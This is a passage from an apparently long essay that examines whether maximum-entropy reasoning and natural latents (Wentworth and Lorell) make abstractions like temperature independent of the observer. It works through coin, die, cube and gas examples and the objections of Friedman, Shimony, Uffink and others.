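More measurements make the temperature a much better latent. With 1,000 thermometers at each end, the average error at each end has a variance of only 0.001. The visitor now finds 6.07 bits of shared information and the lifeguard finds 2.83. They still disagree about the amount, but either can get the temperature to within a few hundredths of a degree from one end of the pool, and neither can leave it out. A chunk of gas is similar, with far more molecules than the pool has thermometers. The engineer still finds zero bits, however many thermometers there are.

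### Two flips of a coin

The pool example took it for granted that the readings had a common cause. Maximum entropy doesn't always provide one.

With no constraints and equal weight on each sequence, maximum entropy makes two flips of a coin independent, as it did the two coins under the cup, so there is nothing for an abstraction to summarise.

Now suppose that somebody thinks the coin may be bent, and treats every possible bias $\theta$ (the probability of heads) as equally probable. The probability of two heads is

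$$\int_0^1\theta^2\,d\theta = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

and the probability of two tails is the same. The remaining third is split between heads-tails and tails-heads. Each flip on its own still has one bit of entropy, but the pair has only 1.918 bits, so the flips share

$$2 - 1.918 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}.$$

This is a small amount because a single flip is weak evidence of a coin's bias, but it grows with more flips. After ten heads in a row, the person with the uniform prior gives the next flip an 11/12 chance of landing heads. The person who maximised entropy over the sequences still gives it 1/2, and would even after a thousand heads. If Carol had maximised entropy over all 2,000 of her flips, she would have learned nothing about the second batch from the first.

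The abstraction here is the bias, and it comes from uncertainty about the bias, which maximising entropy over the flips didn't supply. Jaynes would say that a person who knows that both flips come from the same coin, and that the coin may be bent, has relevant information that the calculation left out. That seems right, so the omission isn't a flaw in the maximum-entropy rule. But it also means that the rule didn't find the abstraction without that information.

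We can also get the 0.08 bits without mentioning a bias. One way is to constrain the flips to match two thirds of the time. Another is to change the reference measure so that it gives equal weight to zero, one and two heads. Both produce the same four probabilities as the uniform prior, so an apparent difference in knowledge can also enter the calculation as a different constraint or reference measure.

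Nor can we avoid the choice by maximising the entropy of the bias and the flips together. A fair coin's flips are more uncertain than a bent coin's, so this calculation favours biases near 1/2. For $n$ flips, with equal weight on equal ranges of bias, it gives

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{n h(\theta)},$$

where $h(\theta)$ is the entropy of one flip in natural units. For 2,000 flips, this puts nearly all the probability within a few percentage points of a fair coin. It would be strange to become surer that a coin is fair just by planning to flip it more often. To get the uniform prior, we have to apply the rule to the bias alone and only then work out the probabilities of the flips. Somebody has to decide that the bias is the thing to be uncertain about.

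### A cable that probably works

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* tests what happens when their predictions differ slightly, using a channel that carries a million bits.

It is like a cable. If the cable works, the output is identical to the input. If it is broken, the output is random and unrelated to the input. Alice is almost certain that the cable works, and gives a probability of only $2^{-50}$ (about one in a quadrillion) to its being broken. Bob gives the same probability to its working.

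For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent over the two ends, because she can read it at either end and it explains everything they share. For Bob, the ends share almost nothing, so the empty latent, which contains no information, is natural. Each latent meets the conditions under its observer's distribution to within about a billionth of a bit. Alice's latent contains a million bits more than Bob's, even though it takes only about 50 bits of evidence to move from either distribution to the other.

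This rules out a general guarantee that agents whose distributions are only a few bits apart have similar natural latents. When a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper asked about approximate agreement, the reply was that the theorems are not always robust to it. (A version based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which favours hypotheses that short computer programs can express, does better.)

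But 50 bits is small only compared with a million. Alice and Bob each think the other is wrong at odds of a quadrillion to one, and it would be surprising if that made no difference to their models. One reader of the post doubted that the result was a defect, and gave the example of a short paper whose decisive experiment makes researchers replace one theory of the brain with another.

The example also supports the charge less than it seems to. There is a variable $L$ that equals the message if the cable works and is blank if it doesn't. Given $L$, the two ends are independent for both Alice and Bob. Anyone who sees one end can work out $L$ except for whether the cable works, which leaves at most one bit of uncertainty, and far less for Alice and Bob. So $L$ is approximately natural for both of them and for anyone whose confidence in the cable lies in between, although Bob has very little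 reason to use it. Alice and Bob disagree enormously about the probability that $L$ is blank, but agree about what each of its values means. The observers in the pool example likewise disagreed about $P(\Lambda)$ but shared the latent.

The post found something similar for latents built by resampling, and gave a general bound on how far two agents' latents of this kind can differ. It called the bound mediocre because the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) considers someone who is unsure which of several distributions is right. Its theorem is that a latent that stays natural however they weight the distributions is approximately natural under each one separately. Such a latent works for observers who are certain of different distributions in the mixture, but someone still has to choose which distributions to include.

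Another proposal in the *Tiny Mixtures* post was to assume that the environment has a single "true distribution" and that both agents look for latents that are natural under it. That would remove the dependence on Alice and Bob, but it would also abandon the ignorance reading, since a distribution that is true of the environment doesn't describe anyone's missing information.

### When observers disagree about what is independent

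The objection that natural abstractions depend on the observer is much harder to answer when observers disagree about $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)$, and therefore about whether the parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the summary $\Lambda$.

Suppose two computers each simulate a box of gas. Alice knows that both programs use the same settings and started from the same random seed, so the simulated gases have identical microstates at every moment. Bob knows that both gases have the same temperature, though not what it is, and knows nothing about the seeds. For Bob, the gases are independent given the temperature, so the temperature is a natural latent. For Alice, the natural latent is the complete microstate, since she could read it off either computer. The temperature is still redundant for her, but it is far from mediating between the gases, because they share every other detail as well.

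Both observers have reasoned correctly from what they know. Bob gets independence because he has no information about a connection, which is also how maximum entropy made two chunks of gas independent given $\beta$. On the ignorance reading, then, the independence that made temperature natural was a fact about Bob. The missing premise is therefore true on this reading, and natural abstractions depend on what observers know.

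The best immediate reply is that Bob has missed something about the computers that he could discover by comparing their outputs, which match. Two real boxes of gas, by contrast, have no common seed, and even if they started in the same microstate, the smallest outside disturbance would soon make them differ in detail. No alien or superintelligence outside the boxes could learn enough about the molecules to predict one box's details from the other's. For any observer who could exist, the temperature would be what the boxes share. Wentworth takes this view of a single gas over time. He holds that only a few quantities help predict its later motion, and that this is a property of the gas itself, whoever is observing it.

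This is a strong reply for gases. It adds a claim about which information observers can get, which makes their shared ignorance a consequence of physics. It doesn't help when observers differ in the constrained variables, the reference measure or the division into parts, because they can differ in those while having the same information.

### What critics of coarse-graining object to

*Coarse-graining* means grouping microstates and ignoring the differences within each group. Several critics call it observer-relative, but they don't all mean the same thing.

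Some of the criticism concerns what observers know. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. Sceptics reply that these networks learn from photographs and text that humans produced, so they may be converging on a human-scale view of the world rather than on the world's own structure. The learning methods also share a preference for simple solutions. A network that had seen only simulations of folding proteins might develop concepts with no human counterpart. A defender can answer that a system trained on all of these data together would converge, but the sceptics respond that the data would still come from instruments that humans designed and pointed at things they found interesting.

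This objection doesn't depend on the ignorance reading. Even if every probability were a physical frequency, networks that had all sampled the same part of the world would tend to agree. The objection is a good reason not to treat their agreement as proof that any mind would share our concepts. It doesn't challenge the mathematics of natural latents, and these sceptics accept that the theorems are sound.

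The most common objection is that we have to choose the variables. To say that a gas has a macrostate, we have to decide which microstates to group together, and the laws that govern the molecules don't determine the grouping. In one thought experiment, an alien can't tell where in a glass of water a drop of ink has fallen, but it can see fine differences in how the ink might spread. For us, the ink goes from a small group of microstates to an enormous one as it spreads, so its entropy rises. The alien puts all the concentrated drops into one large group and the spread-out patterns into many small ones, so for the alien the entropy might fall.

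Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó, in slides on this question, examine a definition of macrostates from the philosophers Hemmo and Shenker that also starts with the observer. A macrostate is a set of microstates that the observer can't tell apart. On this view, macrostates are observer-relative but still objective, because which microstates of a gas look alike to a person is an objective fact about that person and the gas. Hemmo and Shenker think the sets humans can distinguish overlap usefully with the sets that obey the laws of thermodynamics, but that this is a contingent fact about humans.

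Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, argue that the observer chooses only the starting variables, which are ones they can observe and care about. If past values of those variables help predict their future even when the present values are known, the description is incomplete and the observer should refine it. If some distinctions make no difference to the future, the observer should drop them. The resulting states contain everything that past observations can reveal about future ones, and no unnecessary detail. Shalizi and Moore show that the result is unique for a given set of starting variables.

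Their examples include both adding variables and merging states. A magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on which fields it has been in before, but someone who adds its present magnetisation to their list of variables no longer needs that history. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules have no distinct head or tail, so opposite directions predict the same future, and an observer who records them separately should merge them. The alien with the ink would probably have to merge most of its spread-out patterns too, because the molecules move around so quickly that knowing the last pattern would hardly help it predict the next.

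This removes much of the arbitrariness, but not all of it. Someone who starts with the density of a fluid at each point gets the variables of hydrodynamics, while someone who starts with totals for the whole fluid gets those of thermodynamics. Shalizi and Moore say that both descriptions are correct because they answer different questions. Their method also needs the probability of each future given each past, which they take either from a model or from enough data. So once observers agree about those probabilities, they can use the method to work out what follows from a choice of variables.

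*Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014) gives the observer a larger role. It takes a "utilitarian approach", in which a good compression of a system brings a practical benefit, and the user has to state that benefit as a quantity to maximise. Two users with the same information but different purposes could then choose different variables, the kind of dependence Wentworth's argument was meant to avoid.

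The choice of variables is separate from the choice of reference measure, though critics sometimes confuse them. Classical phase space is continuous, so to count microstates we have to divide it into small cells. The size of the cells is arbitrary, but this is mostly harmless. If we halve the width of every cell along each of the $6N$ coordinates of $N$ particles, every macrostate contains $2^{6N}$ times as many cells, and its entropy rises by the same constant, $6Nk_B\ln 2$. Differences in entropy don't change, and neither does the maximum-entropy distribution or the mutual information between parts of the gas. Giving some regions of phase space more weight than others matters much more.

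A commenter on *Entropy and Temperature* ran into this problem while defending an objective temperature. The commenter argued that in almost all microstates of a pan of hot water, the energy is spread among the molecules in the usual way. We can therefore assign nearly every microstate a temperature that doesn't depend on whether we know which microstate the water is in. The commenter then noticed that "almost all" requires a measure, and that we could invent one that gives most of its weight to the exceptional microstates. The argument makes temperature largely independent of what people know, but it still needs a reason for preferring the usual measure.

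Other objections concern the division into parts. Physicists explain the absence of visible quantum effects in everyday objects by *decoherence*, in which interactions with the surroundings make those effects practically unobservable. This explanation requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings, which the basic equation of quantum mechanics doesn't specify. The choice of boundary can affect which states are stable. The critics who raise this objection concede that a large object on Earth usually has an obvious boundary. Locality is a good reason for choosing that boundary, as it was with the two particles on a line.

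Some difficulties that critics raise along with these don't involve an observer. To explain why entropy rises towards the future and not the past, many physicists make an extra assumption about the early universe, that it began in a state of very low entropy. Critics also ask what temperature could summarise, when a gas of molecules and a gas of light can have the same temperature but little in common microscopically. In the maximum-entropy account, the answer is straightforward. $\beta$ is the multiplier on energy, and both molecules and light have energy to exchange.

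## Do people with the same information have to assign the same probabilities?

Jaynes accepted that maximum-entropy probabilities depend on what an observer knows, but argued that they depend on nothing else about the observer. He called it "the most elementary requirement of consistency" that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same probabilities.

The maximum-entropy rule gives people with the same information the same probabilities only if that information also determines the reference measure and the constraints. Critics have disputed that it determines either.

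### A cube of unknown size

The side of a cube is somewhere between 0 and 2 centimetres long, and nobody knows anything else about it. How probable is it that the side is shorter than 1 centimetre? One person spreads probability evenly over the possible lengths and answers 1/2. Another spreads it evenly over the possible volumes, which run from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres. A side of 1 centimetre gives a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, so this person answers 1/8. (Someone who starts from the area of a face gets 1/4.)

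With no constraints, the maximum-entropy rule returns the reference measure. These people have different reference measures, so they can't use the rule to determine who is right.

Jaynes's reply was that they should look for changes that leave them with an equivalent problem, instead of asking which possibilities seem equally probable. Mathematicians call a set of such changes a symmetry group. Someone who has no idea of the cube's scale should assign the same form of distribution in centimetres as in inches. As with the two watches that ran at different speeds, only a weighting proportional to $1/L$ passes this test, where $L$ is the length of the side. It gives equal weight to equal *ratios* of length, and therefore also to equal ratios of volume. If the side is between 0.1 and 2 centimetres,

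$$P(L<1) = \frac{\ln(1/0.1)}{\ln(2/0.1)} = \frac{\ln(1/0.001)}{\ln(8/0.001)} \approx 0.77,$$

where the middle expression uses lengths and the one after it uses volumes. The disagreement has gone.

In the original problem, though, the lower limit was zero, so the total weight is infinite and the method gives no probability distribution. With a positive lower limit, the probability that the side is shorter than 1 centimetre rises towards 1 as the limit shrinks towards zero. The people in the original problem also know that the maximum is 2 centimetres, so they aren't completely ignorant of the scale.

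People can also disagree about which changes leave a problem equivalent. Jaynes considered someone who measures a quantity $\mu$ with errors of typical size $\sigma$ and is ignorant of both. He allowed shifts of $\mu$ and separate rescalings of $\sigma$, which gives a weighting proportional to $1/\sigma$. But a person who switches from centimetres to inches rescales $\mu$ as well, and the same reasoning then gives $1/\sigma^2$. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and two measurements of a rod give 10.1 and 10.3 centimetres. The probability that the true length lies between them is 50% with Jaynes's weighting and 71% with the other. Jaynes's answer is better, because two independent errors fall on opposite sides of the truth half the time. But this argument depends on how errors behave and doesn't follow from "complete ignorance" alone. Jaynes also pointed out that specifying too few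 changes leaves the weighting partly undetermined. For example, someone who specifies only the rescaling of $\sigma$ can multiply the weighting by any function of $\mu$.

His treatment of an unknown probability $\theta$, such as a coin's bias, is more surprising. He imagined a population whose members have read different newspapers and hold all sorts of beliefs about $\theta$. They all receive the same piece of evidence and update on it. If the spread of beliefs across the population is the same afterwards as before, he counted the population as completely ignorant. This requires a weighting of

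$$\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)},$$

which is concentrated near 0 and 1. Jaynes defended it with a jar of an unknown chemical. After seeing one sample dissolve in water, a chemist expects every other sample to dissolve too. The uniform prior gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance, while Jaynes's weighting puts nearly all of the probability on the whole jar's being soluble. He reinterpreted the uniform prior as the knowledge of someone who has already seen one success and one failure.

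The choice of prior greatly affects how much information two flips of a coin share. With the uniform prior, they share 0.08 bits. As the prior approaches Jaynes's weighting, the two flips almost always match, and the shared information approaches one bit. So two people who both say they know nothing about a coin can differ by a factor of twelve on how much information its flips share. Jaynes could fairly answer that these people don't really have the same information, because one of them is already sure that both heads and tails are possible. But this makes his principle hard to test, since anyone can attribute a disagreement to an unstated difference in information.

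### What the laws of motion single out

For microstates, physics gives a better reason for choosing a measure. Suppose two stones of equal mass are falling with 1 and 2 units of momentum. Gravity soon adds 10 units to each, so they have 11 and 12. The gap between their momenta is still 1 unit, but the gap between the *cubes* of their momenta has grown from 7 to 397. Momentum and its cube behave quite differently under the laws of motion, whereas nothing about the cube on the table favoured its side over its volume.

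The general result is Liouville's theorem. As the microstates in any region of phase space move according to the laws of mechanics, the region may stretch into a long, tangled thread, but its volume stays the same. So if a person gives equal weight to equal volumes at noon and works out where the laws carry the microstates, equal volumes will still have equal weight at one o'clock. If they instead gave equal weight to equal ranges of cubed momentum, the motion would change their weighting even though they had learned nothing new.

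This argument narrows the choice of weighting but doesn't settle it. Energy stays constant too, so anyone can multiply the usual weighting by a function of the total energy, and the motion will also preserve the result. (For a large gas whose energy we know, this hardly matters unless the function is extreme.) Liouville's theorem also doesn't show that a person's beliefs should match a weighting the motion preserves. That requires a further assumption, that the probability of a macroscopic state is proportional to the volume of phase space compatible with it, which Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, calls Boltzmann's postulate. The best evidence for the postulate is that its predictions are correct, as they are for the speeds of molecules. But then the measure rests partly on facts about gases that people had to discover, not just on reasoning from ignorance.

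We also can't learn much about ordinary objects from the theorem. If we gave equal weight to equal volumes of phase space for all the atoms in a living room and constrained only their total energy, nearly all of the probability would fall on arrangements that contain no chair. We have to add the chair's existence as further information.

### From an average to an expected value

The maximum-entropy rule needs constraints on probabilities, but people usually have data, which they must first turn into constraints. The standard way is to set the expected value of a quantity equal to its observed average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that there are other ways, that they can lead to very different probabilities, and that Jaynes's argument for the standard one is unsatisfactory.

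If a million tosses of the die average 4.5, the average is nearly 600 standard deviations from what a fair die would give, and it would be unreasonable not to set the expected value very close to 4.5. With only two tosses, a fair die would average 4.5 or more 28% of the time. The usual practice sets the expected value to the observed average in both cases, which gives a six a probability of 0.35. Someone more cautious might require only that the expected value lie within one standard deviation of the observed average. After two tosses, that range includes 3.5, so maximising entropy gives every face a probability of 1/6. After a single toss that lands on six, the usual practice sets the expected value to 6, which forces the probability of a six to be 1.

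Jaynes restricted his rule to *testable* information, meaning that any proposed distribution either clearly agrees with it or clearly doesn't. It is hard to test a distribution against the news that Jones was very pleased to hear that some quantity might be above 100. The mean of previous measurements isn't testable in this sense either, although Jaynes listed it as an obvious example, because it can make a distribution less plausible without contradicting it. A fair die, for instance, can produce two tosses that average 4.5. A past average becomes testable only when someone adds a rule for turning averages into expected values.

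Shalizi thinks the usual practice seems reasonable because people picture distributions with a single sharp peak, where the expected value is close to the most probable one. But in some models of random networks, the probability has two peaks, and the expected value lies between them. A researcher who fits such a model to an observed network by matching averages can get a model that makes the observed network extremely improbable. The energy of a gas in equilibrium usually does have a single sharp peak, so Uffink's objection matters little in that case.

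Another difficulty is that the same data can support many sets of constraints. Suppose that a die has landed only on fours and fives, equally often, in many tosses. Someone who constrains just the average gives a six a probability of 0.35. Someone who also constrains the average of the squares gives it zero, because only fours and fives can match both averages. Jaynes would tell them to use all the information they have. But, as Shalizi notes, a person who constrains the frequency of every outcome gets the observed frequencies back, so maximising entropy adds nothing. He contrasts this with a physicist, who has measured a few macrovariables and has no data on individual molecules from which to choose constraints.

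### Friedman and Shimony's die

In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that the maximum-entropy rule conflicts with conditioning, the usual way of updating probabilities on evidence. In *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (1973), Friedman restates the argument for a system with several possible energies. The same argument applies equally well to a die.

A person knows only that a die has six faces, so the maximum-entropy rule assigns 1/6 to each face and 1/3 to "three or four". She is about to learn the die's long-run average. No possible average would raise her probability for "three or four". It stays at 1/3 if the average is 3.5, falls to 0.28 if the average is 4.5 or, by symmetry, 2.5, and falls to 0.10 if the average is 5.5 or 1.5.

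Conditioning does not allow this. Her present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities that she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer $a$ is:

$$P(\text{3 or 4}) = \sum_a P(\text{3 or 4}\mid a)\,P(a).$$

If no term $P(\text{3 or 4}\mid a)$ is above 1/3, and at least one with nonzero weight is below 1/3, the total is below 1/3. So she can satisfy the equation only if she was certain beforehand that the average would be 3.5. Friedman notes that for a physical system in contact with a large body of matter at an unknown temperature, the equivalent would be certainty that the temperature is infinite.

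Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, proves the result for any quantity with three or more distinct values, and explains why the certainty would be absurd. A die whose centre of mass is off-centre favours some faces over others. To be certain that the average is 3.5, a person would have to give zero probability to nearly every place inside the die where the centre of mass could be. This person would be claiming to know that the die is balanced, whereas Jaynes wanted people to acknowledge their ignorance.

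It helps to see what conditioning does instead. Suppose that someone starts by treating every possible set of six face probabilities as equally plausible, and then conditions on the long-run average:

| Long-run average | Probability of "three or four" by conditioning | Probability of "three or four" by maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 4.5 or 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 5.5 or 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

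An average of 3.5 is evidence against dice that strongly favour ones or sixes, so it makes the middle faces more probable. This rise balances the falls in their probability at other averages. Under maximum entropy, an average of 3.5 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so there is no rise to balance those falls.

Jaynes's defenders gave different replies. In *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, Tribus and Motroni took the result to show that the rule was consistent with Bayes' theorem. As Friedman quotes them, they thought that "the expected value is 3.5" and "I have no reason to prefer any face" mean the same thing. Friedman answered that somebody can have no reason to prefer any face without having positive information about the die's average. Gage and Hestenes argued that equal probabilities already imply an expected value of 3.5. They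 do, but Friedman pointed out that this is only a person's current estimate, and she needn't be certain that evidence won't change it.

The physicist Hobson accepted the certainty and proved that it follows whenever the data do not link one trial to another. Shimony replied that using the same die each time is itself a link, because any weighting affects every toss. He also objected to Hobson's use of maximum entropy on whole sequences of tosses, which makes the tosses independent. A link can exist even if the data contain no information about it, and Shimony found a principle that treats this lack of information as strong evidence against links "highly suspect". The same default to independence made two chunks of gas independent given $\beta$ and kept a person at 1/2 after a thousand heads in a row.

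### Is a constraint something that happens?

A better reply is that the constraint is a condition on the probabilities themselves, not an event. A person can condition on "the toss is even" because it picks out three of the six possible faces, but "the expected value is 4.5" doesn't pick out a set of faces, so Bayes' theorem applied to the six faces can't be used to update on it. On this view, the maximum-entropy rule covers constraints that conditioning can't handle, and the two agree where both apply. For example, if the constraint is that an even number has probability 1, the distribution closest to the uniform one in relative entropy gives 1/3 each to two, four and six, as conditioning does. Kostecki (2012), in *On principles of inductive inference*, accordingly treats Bayes' rule as a special case of updating by relative entropy.

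This shows that the rule isn't outright inconsistent. But the person with the die knows that somebody is about to tell her its average, and she can surely have opinions about what the answer will be. Those opinions belong to a larger space of possibilities that includes the averages as well as the faces. In that space the answer is an event, so Friedman and Shimony's argument applies. To avoid it, she would have to assign no probabilities to what she is going to learn, or accept that her probabilities after learning it will differ from those she would get by conditioning.

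The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised a related objection in papers from 1979 and 1987. Shalizi credits him with showing that maximum entropy is inconsistent with Bayesian inference and has the same problems as the old principle of insufficient reason, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one. That principle caused the trouble with the cube. Seidenfeld argues in part that proper inference has to consider how observations scatter around their expected value. Two tosses that average 4.5 are weak evidence because averages of two tosses vary widely, but the maximum-entropy recipe ignores this.

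Conditioning does produce the maximum-entropy answer in the case Jaynes used to support his rule, a very long series of fair die tosses that happens to average 4.5. Shalizi concludes that maximum entropy works as a shortcut for calculations like this one, not as a rule of inductive logic. The answer holds for a toss picked from within such a series, but the next toss of a die known to be fair still has a 1/6 chance of landing on six, whatever the earlier tosses averaged. A commenter on the post *The zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* similarly noted that conditioning on a past average and then predicting the next result is very different from maximising entropy under a constraint.

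Even people who accept the rule can disagree if they use the same information in a different order. Suppose that two people both learn that a die averages 4.5 and that its latest toss was even. One imposes the average and then rules out the odd faces, which gives a six a probability of 0.59. The other rules out the odd faces and then imposes the average, which gives 0.47. They disagree because the first took the average to describe the die's tosses in general, while the second took it to describe this toss after the news that it was even. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, discuss when to process such information in sequence and when to process it all at once. Their work suggests that Jaynes's principle can still hold in examples like this if people not only share the same facts but also say exactly what each constraint describes.

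### What the consistency axioms prove

Supporters of maximum entropy also have positive arguments for it. John Shore and Rodney Johnson published the most influential one in 1980. They asked how a rule should change a prior distribution when new constraints arrive, and required four things of it:

- It should give a single answer.
- The answer shouldn't depend on the coordinates in which someone describes the system.
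- If someone has separate information about two independent systems, it shouldn't matter whether they treat the systems separately or together.
- If the possible states fall into separate groups, it shouldn't matter whether someone updates the probabilities within each group on their own or as part of the whole.

They concluded that the only rule meeting all four is to choose the distribution with the smallest relative entropy to the prior. If the proof is right, it is a reply to people who accept Jaynes's constraints but prefer to maximise something other than entropy. The proof doesn't establish where the prior comes from, so it can't settle the size of the cube. It also takes the constraints as given, so it doesn't answer Uffink's question about averages.

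*Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II* (Landes, 2015) presents a similar theorem with six conditions. One of them, *obstinacy*, requires that learning something you already believe makes no difference. It implies that a person who gives each face of a die probability 1/6 should keep those probabilities after learning that the average is 3.5. Friedman and Shimony's argument depends on this case, but in the table above conditioning moved the probability from 0.33 to 0.39. Another condition, *independence*, requires a person to treat two variables as independent given a third unless something the person knows makes them dependent given the third. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, this makes the third variable a mediator by default.

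In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1997), Uffink also argued that the uniqueness proofs behind the consistency arguments are flawed or need unreasonably strong assumptions. He argued that the reasonable part of those assumptions allows a wider family of rules, which maximise quantities called Rényi entropies. One of these is $-\ln\sum_i p_i^2$. For a die that averages 4.5, maximising it gives the straight-line distribution that Jaynes considered, in which a six has a probability of 0.31, while the usual maximum-entropy rule gives 0.35.

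The disagreement is about Shore and Johnson's condition on separate systems. If we know that two dice are independent and include this as a constraint, the Rényi rule gives the same answer whether we treat the dice separately or together. If we have no information about a link between them, the Rényi rule makes them somewhat dependent, while maximum entropy makes them independent. Shore and Johnson's proof needs the stronger requirement that we treat systems as independent when we have no information about a link. Someone who shares Shimony's suspicion of that step has no reason to accept the axiom, and without it maximum entropy is no longer the only rule allowed.

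### Preparing for the worst case

Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid gave a different kind of justification in 2004. In their setup, a forecaster must announce a probability $q(x)$ for each face $x$ of a die and then receives a penalty of $-\log_2 q(x)$ for the face that comes up. A confident forecast receives a small penalty if it is right and a large one if it is wrong. The forecaster knows only that the die's expected value is 4.5, and an opponent may choose any die with that expected value.

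With the maximum-entropy forecast, the expected penalty is 2.33 bits whichever die the opponent chooses, because $\ln q(x)$ is a constant plus $\lambda x$. Its expected value therefore depends only on the average number of spots, which is 4.5 for every permitted die. With the straight-line forecast, the expected penalty can be as low as 2.17 bits, if the die lands only on four and five, equally often, or as high as 2.80 bits, if it lands only on one and six. Any forecast other than the maximum-entropy one has an expected penalty above 2.33 bits against some permitted die. The maximum-entropy forecast is therefore the safest choice, whether or not the real die resembles it.

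But the result depends on the penalty. Grünwald and Dawid showed that other penalties have their own versions of entropy, and that under suitable conditions the safest forecast maximises the version that matches the penalty. With a penalty based on squared errors, the safest forecast for this die is the straight line. Two forecasters with the same information but different penalties should then announce different probabilities. Landes likewise treats choosing beliefs as a decision problem that can't be solved without a measure of how good a belief is and a norm for choosing. The logarithmic penalty is arguably the natural one for somebody who cares only about information. Still, the argument lets an observer's purposes affect the probabilities, which Jaynes's account was supposed to prevent. It also assumes that forecasters should prepare for the worst case, although most dice aren't chosen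 by an opponent.

### What agreement would do for abstraction

Suppose that any two minds with the same information did have to assign the same probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. That assumption would then follow for minds with the same information and the same division into parts. Differences in temperament or purpose could not make a variable natural for one of them and not for the other.

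The agreement would cover only minds that share the same information. Alice, who knows that two simulated gases started from the same random seed, and Bob, who doesn't, could still assign different probabilities. Kostecki argues that rules of inference like these are binding only within a community that has accepted the same decisions about how to set up experiments and turn the results into constraints. Human physicists may well form such a community, but natural abstraction is supposed to extend to minds outside it.

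Agreement also wouldn't guarantee that there is an abstraction to find. Two people who maximise entropy over every sequence of 2,000 coin flips will assign the same probabilities, but neither will use the idea that the coin is bent to predict the flips, so both could miss a real bend.

People who represent ignorance differently can still end up with nearly the same probabilities. The person with the uniform prior and the person with a prior close to Jaynes's weighting disagreed greatly about how much information two flips share, but both treat the flips as independent given the bias. If they watch 1,000 flips and see 700 heads, the uniform prior gives the next flip a 69.96% chance of landing heads, and Jaynes's weighting gives 70%. For anything that many observers can watch many times, evidence produces agreement better than a principle about ignorance could.

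A physicist sees only a few macrovariables of a gas, not its microstates, so repeated observation doesn't replace the reference measure the way repeated flips replace a prior about a coin. Agreement about the probabilities of microstates therefore depends on everyone choosing phase-space volume as the measure. The strongest reasons for that choice come from the laws of motion and the success of the predictions it leads to.

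## Can an observer's ignorance explain what a gas does?

A kettle would still boil if nobody assigned probabilities to the water's molecular states, even if everyone who knew the same macrovariables had to assign the same ones. Shalizi raised this problem in *Paradox! Stone-Cold Paradox! Get It Before It's Warm!*, a 2004 blog post. He wrote that if entropy is ignorance, water boils because he becomes sufficiently ignorant of its molecular state, though he admitted that this was an unfair way to put Jaynes's view. But water also boiled a thousand years ago, before anyone knew it had molecules whose state they could be uncertain about.

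Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, make the same objection about heat. Heat is usually said to flow from hot bodies to cold ones because entropy would otherwise fall. If entropy is somebody's uncertainty, they ask, did heat flow the other way before humans existed, and does it do so in distant stars? They also quote the philosopher David Wallace, who attributes a similar objection to the philosophers of physics David Albert and Craig Callender: someone who says that a cup of coffee will almost certainly cool if left alone is describing the coffee, not their own beliefs. Wallace agrees, but finds it a mystery what the probabilities could be, if not beliefs, when the underlying laws are deterministic.

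An observer's ignorance can't make water boil, whether the observer is real or imaginary. This is a problem for the common reply that the uncertainty belongs to an ideal observer, who understands molecules perfectly but has only our thermometer and pressure gauge. The reply does handle the case of water a thousand years ago, because an ideal observer doesn't have to have existed.

Why the water boiled and why someone should have expected it to boil are separate questions. It boiled because the stove gave its molecules energy and they moved according to the laws of physics. Someone who knew only the temperature and pressure should have expected this because nearly all the microstates compatible with that information lead to boiling. A follower of Jaynes needs probabilities only to answer the second question.

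This is a good answer to the charge that ignorance makes water boil, but it is incomplete. The exact microstate of the water in one kettle explains why that kettle boiled, and if the water had frozen on the stove, its microstate would have explained that equally well. But it doesn't explain why kettles always boil, even though no two ever have the same microstate. They always boil because nearly all of the microstates lead to the same result, which would be true even if nobody were ignorant. Ignorance explains only why people have to rely on this fact instead of following each molecule.

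Natural abstraction involves a claim about minds and a claim about the world. Ignorance can support the claim that minds will use temperature, since every mind is ignorant of nearly all the molecules around it. The claim that temperature is a good summary needs something like the fact about nearly all microstates. Jaynes's own argument for the second law depends more on facts of this kind than on anybody's ignorance.

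### Jaynes's argument for the second law

Suppose that an experimenter has a gas in an insulated box, at equilibrium. They change something, perhaps by moving a piston or removing a partition, and wait for the gas to settle down again. Jaynes argued in 1965 that its entropy can't be lower at the end:

1. The experimenter sets the macrovariables at the start but can't control the microstate, which varies from one run to the next. Let $W_0$ be the phase-space volume of the microstates that could reasonably occur.
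2. The laws of mechanics carry each of these to a later microstate. By Liouville's theorem, the region they occupy changes shape but keeps its volume, $W_0$.
3. If the experiment is reproducible, every run ends with the same values of the macrovariables. All the microstates in the final region must therefore be compatible with those values.
4. Let $W'$ be the volume of *all* the microstates compatible with the final values, including any that this experiment could never produce. The final region fits inside this larger one, so $W_0 \le W'$.
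5. Entropy is $k_B$ times the logarithm of the volume, so it has not decreased.

The same reasoning works for a machine with a finite number of states. If ten possible starting states lead to ten different final states, and a green light is on in each final state, then the machine has at least ten states in which the light is on.

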